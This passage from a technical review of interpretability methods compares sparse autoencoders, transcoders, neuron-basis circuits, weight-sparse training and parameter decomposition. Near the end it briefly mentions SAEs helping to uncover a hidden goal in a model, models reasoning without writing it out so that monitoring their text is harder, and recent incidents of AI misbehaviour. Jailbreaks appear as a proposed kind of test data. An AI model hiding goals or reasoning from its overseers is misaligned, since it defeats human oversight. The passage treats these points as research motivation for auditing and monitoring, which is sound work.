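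The supervised vectors also gave a clear circuit. When the team split the attention scores into interactions between pairs of vectors, many interactions were close to zero, and the few large ones were those that the known circuit required. The mechanism therefore has a short, readable description, so if an SAE gives a tangled graph at the same places, the dictionary is at least part of the cause.

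To test SAEs without assuming anything about what their latents mean, the team searched for the best small edit. Let $h_s$ be the original activation and $h_t$ the activation from a sentence that differs in one property. The search looks for a set $R$ of latents to remove and a set $A$ to add, with at most $k$ latents in total, that minimise

$$\Big\|\,h_s-\sum_{i\in R}z_i^{(s)}d_i+\sum_{i\in A}z_i^{(t)}d_i-h_t\Big\|_2 .$$

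Finding the exact optimum would take too long, so the search is greedy.

| Dictionary | Result of editing |
|---|---|
| Supervised | One vector removed and one added were enough |
| SAE trained on the task's sentences | With 2 to 6 edits, it could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the recipient |
| SAE trained on web text | It often needed 32 or more edits for a clear effect |
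| Random fixed decoder, trained on the task's sentences | It did much worse than the ordinary SAE trained on the same sentences, and about as well as the one trained on web text |

In the last row, learned decoder directions clearly helped when the training data matched the task, but the web-text dictionaries, the kind people normally use, gave no more control than random directions fitted to the task. Their edits also removed more of the activation than the supervised edits did, sometimes nearly all of it. These dictionaries were weak by later standards, with an L0 mostly between 2 and 12, and the team did not tune them exhaustively. The comparison also favored the random baseline, because its encoder was trained on the task's sentences.

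The splitting of two-valued properties, described earlier, can complicate a simple circuit. At one attention head, SAEs spread the order of the names over at least ten latents, each active on a small and mostly separate group of sentences. A graph for one sentence would show a hard-to-interpret latent instead of "Mary comes first", and the graph for the next sentence could show a different one. The latents were more similar across seeds and datasets than expected by chance, so the splitting was not just an accident of one run.

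These dictionaries also had few latents for the giver's name, so a graph built from them would presumably assign much of the giver's influence to error nodes. But the web-text dictionaries contained many latents whose meanings matched the heads' known functions. A dictionary can therefore help identify what a component does even when its latents are too fragmented to control it.

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a similar mismatch with a cross-layer transcoder. Goodfire used prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", which GPT-2 should complete with a later year. In the known circuit, MLP neurons promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones, for any starting year.

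The transcoder's graph contained latents that respond just before larger numbers. But the latent with the strongest effect on the prediction "18" promoted large years almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote "62" even for a war that began in 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. A graph for a war that began in 1760 would leave that latent out, although GPT-2 presumably compares the years the same way in both cases. Goodfire selected the latents from a single prompt and chose clear examples by hand, so the study doesn't show how typical they are.

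### How each defect alters a graph

A small example can show how the defects described earlier would change a graph. Suppose a model represents the features "plural subject" and "medical text" at the end of a phrase, along perpendicular unit vectors $f_p$ and $f_m$. Its score for a plural verb, $x$, is twice the strength of the first feature, and its score for medical vocabulary, $y$, equals the strength of the second. After "The doctors", both features have strength 1, so $x=2$ and $y=1$. After "The dogs", only the first is present, again with strength 1, so $x=2$ and $y=0$.

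| Dictionary | Graph for "The doctors" | Graph for "The dogs" |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "Plural subject" adds 2 to $x$; "medical text" adds 1 to $y$ | "Plural subject" adds 2 to $x$ |
| Splitting | "Plural people" adds 2 to $x$; "medical text" adds 1 to $y$ | "Plural animals" adds 2 to $x$ |
| Absorption | "Doctors" adds 2 to $x$; "medical text" adds 1 to $y$ | "Plural subject" adds 2 to $x$ |
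| Merging | Mixed latent adds 2 to $x$ and 0.4 to $y$; error adds 0.6 to $y$ | Mixed latent adds 2 to $x$ and 0.4 to $y$; error adds −0.4 to $y$ |
| Missing latent | "Plural subject" adds 2 to $x$; error adds 1 to $y$ | "Plural subject" adds 2 to $x$ |

The totals for $x$ and $y$ are the same in every row, so checking that a graph adds up to the model's output can't reveal which dictionary is faithful.

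**Splitting** can change which node appears in the graph for one prompt and remove nodes from a circuit averaged over many. In the example, the graph for each prompt is still small, but its node for a plural subject depends on whether the subject is a person, an animal or an object. If these three kinds of subject are equally common, each narrow latent has an average effect of about 0.67, while a single plural latent would have an effect of 2. If the researcher keeps only nodes with an effect above 1, all three narrow latents are dropped and the circuit has no node for plural subjects.

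When several split latents are active together, edges multiply faster than nodes. If an earlier feature and a later one are each split into three latents, the single edge between them becomes nine. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced transcoder graphs in image generators and found that a feature they named often stood for two to six latents active on the same tokens, so two such features could have up to 36 edges between them. Even after they combined each latent's activity across positions, a graph typically had 900 to 1,000 nodes and at least 270,000 edges. Pruning removed about 90% of the edges but less than 60% of the nodes.

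**Absorption** makes one mechanism look like two, so a reader of the graphs would conclude that the model has a general rule for "dogs" and a memorised one for "doctors". Suppose "doctors" is the subject in a fifth of the prompts. The "doctors" latent then has an average effect of only 0.4, so a threshold of 1 removes it from the circuit. If the researcher tests the circuit by fixing that latent at its average value of 0.2, $x$ falls from 2 to 0.4 on exactly the "doctors" prompts. Absorption might help explain why some circuits work well on many prompts and fail almost completely on others, but nobody has tested this.

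An intervention can expose absorption if it targets the direction, not just the latent. After "The doctors", setting the "plural subject" latent to zero changes nothing because the latent is already inactive, but removing the direction $f_p$ from the activation lowers $x$ by 2.

**Merging** joins two separate paths at one node. The mixed latent in the table has the decoder direction $f_p+0.4f_m$. Squared error favours this direction if 40% of plural subjects occur in medical text and "medical text" has no latent of its own. In the graph, plural subjects then appear to promote medical vocabulary, even in a text about dogs. An intervention on the latent would confirm this edge, because the latent's direction contains some of $f_m$, but the edge is misleading about the model's features. The error of −0.4 after "The dogs" is a useful warning, since it cancels a contribution that the model never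 made.

**A missing or dead latent** has the most visible effect. Here the whole input to $y$ comes from an error node, so the replacement score would fall. After splitting or absorption, the narrower latents can account for the activation completely without lowering the score, so a graph with few errors can still contain the wrong nodes.

All four effects follow from how such graphs are built, but how often each occurs in real circuits is unknown. The example also leaves out complications such as attention and later nonlinear layers, which can amplify small differences between latents.

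### Counting characters

Some circuits look complicated because latents are an awkward way to describe the model's representation. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in text with a fixed line width. The model has to count the characters on the current line, compare the count with that width, and judge whether the next word will fit.

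The team began with an attribution graph for a prompt whose last line was 42 characters long. The graph included one latent active at about 35 to 55 characters and another active at about 45 to 65. Across many texts, they found ten such latents for the character count. Their ranges overlapped and grew wider for larger counts, and for most counts two latents were active at once.

The team then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These 150 averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The ten latents were like markers along the curve, and mixtures of neighbouring latents reconstructed it closely. To test whether the model used the curve, the researchers moved an activation from one count to another:

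$$h' = h-\mu_{42}+\mu_c ,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the average activation for count $c$. They did this at a few early layers, adjusting the counts on the last two tokens together. Changing only the six-dimensional part was enough to alter where the model broke the line. Removing that part from a layer harmed predictions mainly when the next token was a line break.

The geometric description also makes the next step simpler to describe. Attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up with the curve for the line width at a particular offset. Each head's match is strongest when a certain number of characters remain, and several heads with different offsets together give a precise estimate of that number. If ten latents represented the count and ten the line width, a description in terms of latents would involve 100 pairs for each head, while the geometric description uses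 one rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra burden of many small pieces a "complexity tax".

The counting latents in this case appeared in dictionaries of different sizes, but some split according to line width. A different dictionary would therefore give a graph with different nodes. The curve would stay the same, because it comes from average activations rather than a dictionary. Even with one dictionary, graphs for lines of 20 and 120 characters would have different counting nodes, although the mechanism is the same.

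However, geometry cannot generally replace latents. The researchers had to know which quantity to average over, and they learned this from the latents. They had first tried probes and interventions without looking at a graph, but made little progress because they were looking for quantities the model did not represent cleanly. Many concepts also lack an obvious numerical scale.

An idealised curve can also miss part of the mechanism. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) modelled the character count as a fixed helix. Removing the dimensions of the helix had little effect on line breaking within the original range but caused larger errors as lines grew wider. Over counts from 20 to 300, the helix explained only 18% of the variation in the original model.

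Automatic labels may hide this kind of structure. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found latents in open models whose activity rises and falls with position in the line, but automatic descriptions often missed their role in counting. A researcher relying on those labels could have all the right nodes in the circuit and still overlook the counting mechanism.

### Training a dictionary on the model's output

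Ordinary training doesn't consider what later layers do with an activation. End-to-end training does. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, inserted the reconstruction into GPT-2 Small, ran the remaining layers, and trained the dictionary to preserve the model's predictions:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{e2e}}=\mathrm{KL}(\hat y,y)+\lambda\|z\|_1 .$$

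Here $y$ and $\hat y$ are the next-token probabilities without and with the reconstruction, and the KL divergence measures how much they differ. The model's weights stay fixed. The loss has no term for the activation itself, so the dictionary can leave out anything that doesn't affect the output.

It can also preserve the output in the wrong way, by sending the computation through later layers along a route that the original model doesn't use. A second version therefore adds a penalty for changing the activations at later layers:

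$$\mathcal L_{\text{e2e+ds}}=\mathcal L_{\text{e2e}}+\frac{\beta}{n}\sum_{k>\ell}\|\hat h^{(k)}-h^{(k)}\|_2^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the dictionary's layer and $n$ is the number of later layers included. The table compares three dictionaries for layer 6 that harm the model's predictions by similar amounts.

| Training target | L0 | Live latents | Increase in model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
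| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later activations | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Fewer active latents should mean smaller circuit graphs. If two connected layers each had about 69 active latents on a token, there would be roughly 4,800 possible edges between them. With 37 each, there would be about 1,400. Braun and colleagues did not trace circuits, so whether the graphs would also be more accurate remains untested.

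The new dictionaries seemed to split features less. In one group of latents for the words "by" and "from", the ordinary dictionary had separate latents for phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "stop by". The dictionary trained on the output and later activations had latents that responded to these words in many contexts.

The counts of 593 latents and 2, mentioned at the start, come from this second version. Braun and colleagues arranged the latents for layer 10 on a map that placed similar directions together. The counts cover only one region of that map, so their ratio doesn't describe the dictionaries as a whole. The latents in that region pointed partly away from the direction in which activations vary most. After the first token, replacing the activation's component along that direction with one from another text changed the output by a KL divergence of only 0.01.

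The version trained only on the output has serious drawbacks for circuits. Its activations at later layers were much further from the originals, which suggests a different computation. At layer 10, its reconstructions were typically only 15% as long as the original activations, though the model could partly compensate because it rescales activations before using them. The latents also differed greatly between seeds, so many sets of directions can apparently produce the same output. Adding the penalty on later activations largely solved both problems. Either version took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train as an ordinary dictionary.

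### Training for sparse connections

A circuit also needs few edges, and sparse latents don't guarantee that. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, trained two TopK dictionaries together, one on an MLP's input $x$ and one on its output $y$, with a penalty on the connections between them:

$$\mathcal L=\|x-\hat x\|_2^2+\|y-\hat y\|_2^2+\frac{\lambda}{k^2}\sum_{i,j}|J_{ij}|,\qquad J_{ij}=\frac{\partial z^{(y)}_i}{\partial z^{(x)}_j}.$$

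Each $J_{ij}$ is the slope of an output latent with respect to an input latent. Computing every slope would be impractical, because with 32,000 latents in each dictionary and 1,000 tokens in a batch there would be about a trillion. But only $k$ latents are active on each side, so at $k=32$ only 1,024 slopes per token can differ from zero. For an MLP of the kind used in GPT-2, the slope formula given earlier yields all of these in three matrix multiplications. Training a pair on Pythia-70M took 72 minutes, compared with 33 for a single ordinary SAE, so the penalty adds little to the time needed to train two dictionaries.

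On Pythia models, the method greatly reduced the number of large slopes while only slightly worsening reconstruction and the model's predictions. Automated interpretability scores were about the same as for ordinary SAEs. Stronger penalties did more harm, almost all of it to the output dictionary.

Two latents with a small slope between them may still be connected, because a larger change could push a neuron past its threshold. Farnik and colleagues tested this by lowering active input latents, whose median value was 2.5, by 1. For 97.7% of pairs, the slope predicted the size of the change in the output latent almost exactly. The connections were much sparser in trained transformers than in ones with random weights, and the penalty made a larger difference in the trained ones. This suggests that the method finds structure the model learned, which can't be established from high interpretability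 scores alone.

The penalty could still favour a misleading dictionary. In the "doctors" example, absorption replaces an edge from a general latent with an edge from a specific one, so the number of connections on each text stays the same. Farnik and colleagues also worked with one MLP at a time and did not trace a circuit through several layers. Their slopes are rarely exactly zero, so a researcher still has to choose which ones to ignore.

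Sparsely connected transcoders avoid that choice by learning which connections exist. They combine cross-layer transcoders with SAEs on the attention outputs, and multiply each matrix $V$ of virtual weights by a learned mask $M$ of zeros and ones:

$$\tilde z_{\text{later}}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{\text{earlier}}(M\odot V)\,\tilde z_{\text{earlier}}\Big).$$

Two latents are then connected either on every text or on none. Training runs the dictionaries once on the model's real activations and once through the masked connections. The loss penalises reconstruction errors in both runs, differences between the runs, and the number of connections that remain. Including the run on real activations makes it harder for the masked network to produce the right activations through a different computation from the model's.

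In a preliminary experiment on Pythia-70M, allowing more connections reduced the reconstruction error, and at a median of about 100 connections per latent, many latents and connections seemed to make sense. But most latents died in some of the dictionaries, and the error remained high, partly because errors in early layers build up in later ones. Memory is also an obstacle, because a mask between two dictionaries of 32,768 latents each has about a billion entries. Splitting makes it harder to keep the number of connections small, because a later latent that depends on the feature "animal" may have to connect separately to "elephant", "lizard", "cat" and many others.

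Neither approach explains where attention patterns come from. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) addresses this by training the language model further so that its attention uses few connections, and then tracing it with cross-layer transcoders. On GPT-2, a graph that includes attention then took several minutes instead of several hours, because inactive connections between tokens contribute exactly nothing. However, the resulting circuit describes the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

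## Do clear circuits need a learned dictionary at all?

Every method discussed so far adds a second set of learned units and traces the circuit through them. These added units introduce reconstruction errors, absorption and mixed latents, so some researchers propose building circuits from parts the model already has.

Learned dictionaries also have practical drawbacks. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* points out that following a circuit through a model's training takes extra computation to keep the dictionaries usable. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, add that a transcoder computes a different kind of function from the MLP it imitates. This makes it hard to tell which weights are responsible for a latent, or to edit those weights with predictable results.

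The usual reason given for needing a learned dictionary is superposition. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* holds that each neuron contributes to different features in different contexts. If so, a circuit made of neurons should be very large, unreadable or both.

### Circuits made of neurons

The size of a neuron circuit depends heavily on what one counts as a neuron. In Llama 3.1, as in most recent language models, an MLP neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream $x$:

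$$h_i=\mathrm{SiLU}(g_i^\top x)\,(p_i^\top x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(a)=a\,s(a),\qquad \mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i h_i\,w_i .$$

Here $s(a)$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $a$ increases, and $w_i$ is the fixed vector that neuron $i$ adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons with SAEs, including those for the Pythia subject-verb circuits, used the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons. Those coordinates are arbitrary, because rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights that read and write it would give a model that behaves the same. The same is not true of the values $h_i$, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. On Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of $h_i$ values were about a hundred times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates.

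To estimate each neuron's effect, the team also replaced integrated gradients, which needed ten backward passes in this experiment, with RelP, which needs one. Like an attribution graph, RelP holds the normalisation scales and attention patterns fixed, and it also fixes the factor $s(a)$ in every neuron. The only remaining nonlinear step is the product of a neuron's two readings, and RelP halves the product's slope with respect to each reading.

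For example, suppose the two readings are 2 and 3. Since $s(2)$ is about 0.88, the neuron's value is $2\times0.88\times3$, or about 5.3. With $s$ held fixed, each reading would get credit for the full 5.3, for a total of 10.6. Halving the slopes brings the total back to 5.3. Holding $s(a)$ fixed also partly reproduces integrated gradients, because $s(a)$ is exactly the average slope of SiLU between 0 and $a$.

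On the subject-verb benchmark, RelP found circuits of about 200 neurons with near-perfect faithfulness and completeness. These circuits were about as small and faithful as circuits built from public SAEs on the same model's MLP outputs, even though the SAE circuits could include error nodes. Neurons also did well when chosen without contrasting pairs of sentences, a setting closer to ordinary text.

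These circuits cover only part of the model, because the attention layers ran normally. They also have far more connections than anyone could read. When the team selected edges as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

The team then traced how Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", a task that Anthropic had studied with cross-layer transcoders. For the Dallas question, the method selected 257 neurons. The team picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These matched the groups in Anthropic's graph, although Anthropic had studied a different model. Suppressing the "Texas" group made Llama name the capitals of other states, and five of the six groups changed the top answer when the team adjusted them. For most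 of 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state.

This is good evidence that readable neurons take part in the computation. However, the labelled neurons make up less than a tenth of the circuit, and the team knew from the earlier work which groups to look for. The team also lists the number of neurons as a limitation and calls for better ways to cluster and describe them.

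### Are neurons already readable?

Cammarata makes a much stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026. He argues that researchers misread the evidence that convinced them neurons were hopelessly mixed, including evidence he had helped produce.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network in which almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, without changing its size or data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, each neuron covered a broader category, such as many kinds of car. If a shortage of neurons forced networks to combine unrelated things, the neurons in these versions should have been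 the most mixed.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its role step by step to related cases. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the combination was arbitrary.

In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main role, about 7% had two related roles, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one role and which weak activations are ignored, and he presents the essay as a working hypothesis.

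In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea more systematically, in three ways. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which only some of the MLPs run on each token.

The first was pruning, where removing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its extreme values, above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. But in a layer with 4,000 neurons running, the remaining 7.8% would still be about 310 nodes per token, more than most dictionaries use. A small average rise in loss can also hide larger failures on unusual text.

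The second test grouped a neuron's activations by the neuron's role. For many texts, the team traced which earlier neurons drove the activation and which later neurons it affected, then clustered these small circuits into "modes". Two texts that look unrelated can belong to the same mode if the neuron has the same role in both. Most neurons had only one mode, or had one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect.

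In the third test, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model that saw only a neuron's description could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is easier to rule out than a near miss. In another version, the judge predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. Using these predictions in place of the real values undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, measured against the most the test could restore. The descriptions also helped the agents write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

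These percentages don't show that neurons are special, because an agent that can keep testing and rewriting a description might do well on almost any direction in activation space, just as dictionaries with random parts got good interpretability scores. Tigges and colleagues therefore included random directions as a baseline in their analysis of what neurons compute. The gap between the results for neurons and for random directions is the best measure of whether neurons are special.

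### What a neuron contributes

Part of the disagreement comes from judging neurons by the texts that activate them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John. The neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture when judged by its inputs, even though its effect on the output is simple.

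They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This matters for attribution graphs, which explain one prompt at a time. A neuron with different roles on different texts can still be a clear node in each graph, although its label has to change from one graph to the next. Such a neuron causes more problems in a circuit averaged over many texts.

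Readable neurons would not remove interference between weights either. A model usually has far more neurons than its residual stream has dimensions, so the vectors that neurons write to the stream must overlap.

Image networks also provide contrary evidence. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that the principal components of activations in AlexNet, another early image network, explained it more completely and more clearly than its neurons did. Cammarata's argument about architecture could explain this, since AlexNet lacks the later improvements, but nobody has repeated the comparison on the models he studied.

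### The choice of test data

A further objection came within days of the second Goodfire study. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (2026), the LessWrong writer testingthewaters argues that the results are only as general as the texts behind them. Interpretability is supposed to help predict what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, so success on familiar text is weak evidence. The post suggests five harder kinds of text:

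- new patterns that the model must learn from the prompt itself
- random words strung together
- "glitch" tokens and phrases known to produce strange behaviour
- system prompts and other documents that developers emphasise in training
- jailbreaks and other malicious prompts

The concern is reasonable, particularly because Tigges and colleagues' results are strongest for large activations. A neuron that is weakly active on ordinary text could become important on a jailbreak, where its description might be wrong. Shone and Dunlap also cite work from 2021 in which explanations of neurons changed with the dataset.

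Dictionaries have the same weakness, as Dorrell's tests on French and computer code showed. For neurons, the only risk with unfamiliar text is that their descriptions turn out to be wrong. A dictionary's training data also determine which latents exist, so unfamiliar text may contain features that no latent represents.

### Training the model with sparse weights

If an ordinary model's circuits have too many connections, researchers can train a model with fewer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was non-zero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places.

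This differs from training for sparse activations, which Bricken and colleagues had tried and abandoned. A neuron that is rarely active can still combine unrelated inputs, but it is less able to if it has only a few connections.

To compare circuits, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations. For each task they learned an on-off mask over neurons, attention channels and places in the residual stream, and mean-ablated everything the mask excluded. Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same overall loss. Deleting only the circuit severely harmed performance on its task.

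One circuit decides whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP read the opening mark. One detects that there is a quotation mark, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
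3. The head copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

This circuit uses 9 of the main components' 41 connections to the rest of the model, so a complete account of those components would have to cover the other 32 too. Some of the nodes also respond to things outside the task.

Researchers used another circuit to correctly predict a failure. The model chooses whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the tokens so far and comparing the average with a threshold. One open bracket in 10 tokens gives 0.1, and two give 0.2. But two open brackets in 20 tokens also give 0.1, so the model should confuse a long nested list with a short flat one. The model did make more mistakes on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score, because the researchers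 predicted the failure before observing it.

However, sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Larger models gave a better trade-off between ability and circuit size, but the team struggled to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits readable. The team interpreted three circuits by hand, which it chose because they looked simple, and each took about a day.

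To explain an existing model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. The results are preliminary. Each bridge is a kind of SAE whose latents are the sparse model's activations, so this approach again relies on a second model that may not compute things the same way as the original.

### Splitting the weights into components

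Parameter decomposition keeps the original model and divides its weights instead of its activations. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^\top ,$$

in which component $c$ reads the activation along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. A small correction makes the sum exact. There can be more components than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method allows for superposition.

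For each component and token, a separate network estimates an importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1. Training pushes these values towards zero. At the same time, the model must give nearly the same output when its weights become

$$W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top,\qquad g_c\le m_c\le 1 .$$

An important component has to stay on, but an unimportant one may take any strength from 0 to 1. Training sets some of these strengths at random and others adversarially, searching for the combination that does the most harm.

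This requirement discourages splitting. Suppose training split a component that handles plural subjects into three narrower ones for people, animals and objects, each supplying the whole effect on its own texts. The output would be right if only the important component were on, but the other two may be on as well, which could make the effect up to three times as large as it should be. An SAE or transcoder doesn't have this problem, because its inactive latents are always exactly zero.

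Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They trained decompositions with half, one, two and four times the 38,912 components in their main version. The number of components active at least once per million tokens stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 throughout. In transcoders and cross-layer transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, nearly all latents were in use at both sizes. The team examined the extra latents' directions and concluded that they were splits of existing ones.

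The decompositions had about the same sparsity and accuracy at all four sizes, so keeping the count constant didn't make either worse. This result is the clearest available contrast with how dictionaries behave, but it comes from one language model, and the team's other examples are even smaller. A stable number of components also doesn't prove that each one is a real unit of the model. Some appeared to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of the reading along $v_c$.

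The accuracy is modest. The table's last column gives the share of the model's original training compute needed to reach the same loss.

| Components left on | Loss | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Each at a random permitted strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with non-zero importance | 2.94 | 12% |

The decomposition in the last row uses an average of about 205 components per token across the whole model. The GPT-4 dictionary mentioned at the start used a similar number for a single layer, though such figures are hard to compare between models. The decomposition also failed under prolonged adversarial search, with the divergence between its predictions and the original model's rising from 0.8 after 20 steps to 25 after 160.

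When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four MLPs at once, their method preserved predictions better than transcoders did at the same sparsity. However, they had trained their method on the model's output and the transcoders on each layer's activations. With matched objectives, their method had no clear advantage, although the transcoders were more prone to overfit whatever objective they were trained on. Their method was about as interpretable as ordinary transcoders once the team ignored components with an importance below 0.1.

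The method has a clearer advantage in attention layers, which transcoders leave unexplained. Bushnaq and colleagues found a pair of components that makes the model attend to recent tokens. The pair is spread over several attention heads, so studying one head at a time would have revealed only parts of the mechanism. Removing one member of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing other components of the same kind had little effect.

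Decomposing weights and training a dictionary are more alike than they look. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) shows that a transcoder can be written as a parameter decomposition. An active latent with encoder direction $v_c$ and decoder direction $u_c$ adds $u_c(v_c^\top x)$, just as a component does. Unlike components, though, a transcoder's pieces don't have to add up to the model's weights, and the output doesn't have to stay about the same when inactive pieces are switched on. Those requirements could perhaps be added to transcoder training, and Bushnaq and colleagues' method already relies on a learned network to determine which components matter.

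### What a learned dictionary still offers

A dictionary can do the grouping that researchers have to do by hand with neuron circuits. In the Dallas example, people had to find 23 useful neurons among 257 and sort them by meaning. A good latent combines the contributions of many neurons into one node, and training finds it without anyone naming the concept first. Dictionaries also work on the residual stream, which has no neurons. Researchers have already trained them on large commercial models, whereas the weight-sparse and decomposed models are tiny by current standards.

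Learned dictionaries are most useful for finding things that nobody knew to look for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team credit SAEs with revealing that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with helping to uncover a hidden goal in a model. Similarly, latents led researchers to the character-counting curve. But once the target is known, the team recommends building a labelled dataset and studying the target directly. Neurons can serve some of the same purposes and need no extra training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, though they usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

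Two of the laboratories that did most to develop dictionaries have since moved effort away from full reverse-engineering. Google DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025. Nanda and colleagues explain that near-complete understanding still seemed far out of reach, and that lower reconstruction error had been a poor guide to whether SAEs were becoming more useful. SAE-based classifiers had mostly failed to generalise better than simpler ones, and results on removing knowledge from models were similarly poor. The team now favours problems on the way to making advanced AI safe and uses measurable tasks to check progress, though it doesn't argue that ambitious work should stop. Anthropic's team described a similar shift in December 2026. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives more urgent reasons: models increasingly solve problems without writing out their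 reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from their text alone, and investigating recent incidents of misbehaviour requires examining what was happening inside the model. Anthropic still uses SAEs, and its June 2026 research updates included a new variant.

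## Do features and circuits found in one model hold in others, and what would make them?

Most results so far come from one or two models each, and many of those models are small. Saying that a result generalises can mean that a dictionary still works on text unlike its training data, that it still works after developers fine-tune the model, or that a feature or circuit recurs in a separately trained model. These claims need separate evidence, because a dictionary could work on new text and after fine-tuning even if no other model had the same features.

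### New data

A dictionary fits text like its training data best, as Dorrell's tests on foreign languages and computer code showed.

Peng and colleagues tested whether dictionaries trained on different text learn the same latents. In one comparison, they trained one dictionary only on datasets built from Wikipedia and the other only on the remaining datasets. In another, they split the datasets at random. As reported earlier, 26 to 59% of decoder directions overlapped. This range hardly changed when they matched latents by activity (22 to 61%) or rejected latents with more than one close counterpart (25 to 57%), so near-duplicates do not explain the overlap.

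Dictionaries trained on the same data from different seeds also differ, so the data probably doesn't explain all of the mismatch. Latents common in both datasets were the most likely to match. A dictionary is therefore least dependable for topics rare in its training text.

### From base model to chat model

Developers turn a base model, which continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations. A dictionary trained on the base model often still works on the chat model. On Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary raised the chat model's loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for a dictionary trained on the chat model. But the base dictionary explained less of the variance (61% instead of 69%) and used more latents per token (126 instead of 101). A circuit built from it would have more nodes and larger errors, even though the model's predictions barely changed.

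Transfer in the other direction was worse. The chat dictionary raised the base model's loss by 0.28, while the base model's own dictionary raised it by 0.12. These figures exclude the small share of tokens whose activations have extremely large norms, on which transferred dictionaries failed badly. The figures also come from ordinary text, so they don't measure how well a base dictionary describes what is special about a chat model. Dictionaries did not transfer on the first 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, where fine-tuning had changed the weights by an unusually large amount.

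### Crosscoders and false differences

A dictionary trained only on the base model may have no latent for a feature that fine-tuning adds. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, proposed training one dictionary on both models together. The encoder of this crosscoder reads both models' activations on the same text and produces a single code $z$, but each latent has a separate decoder direction for each model:

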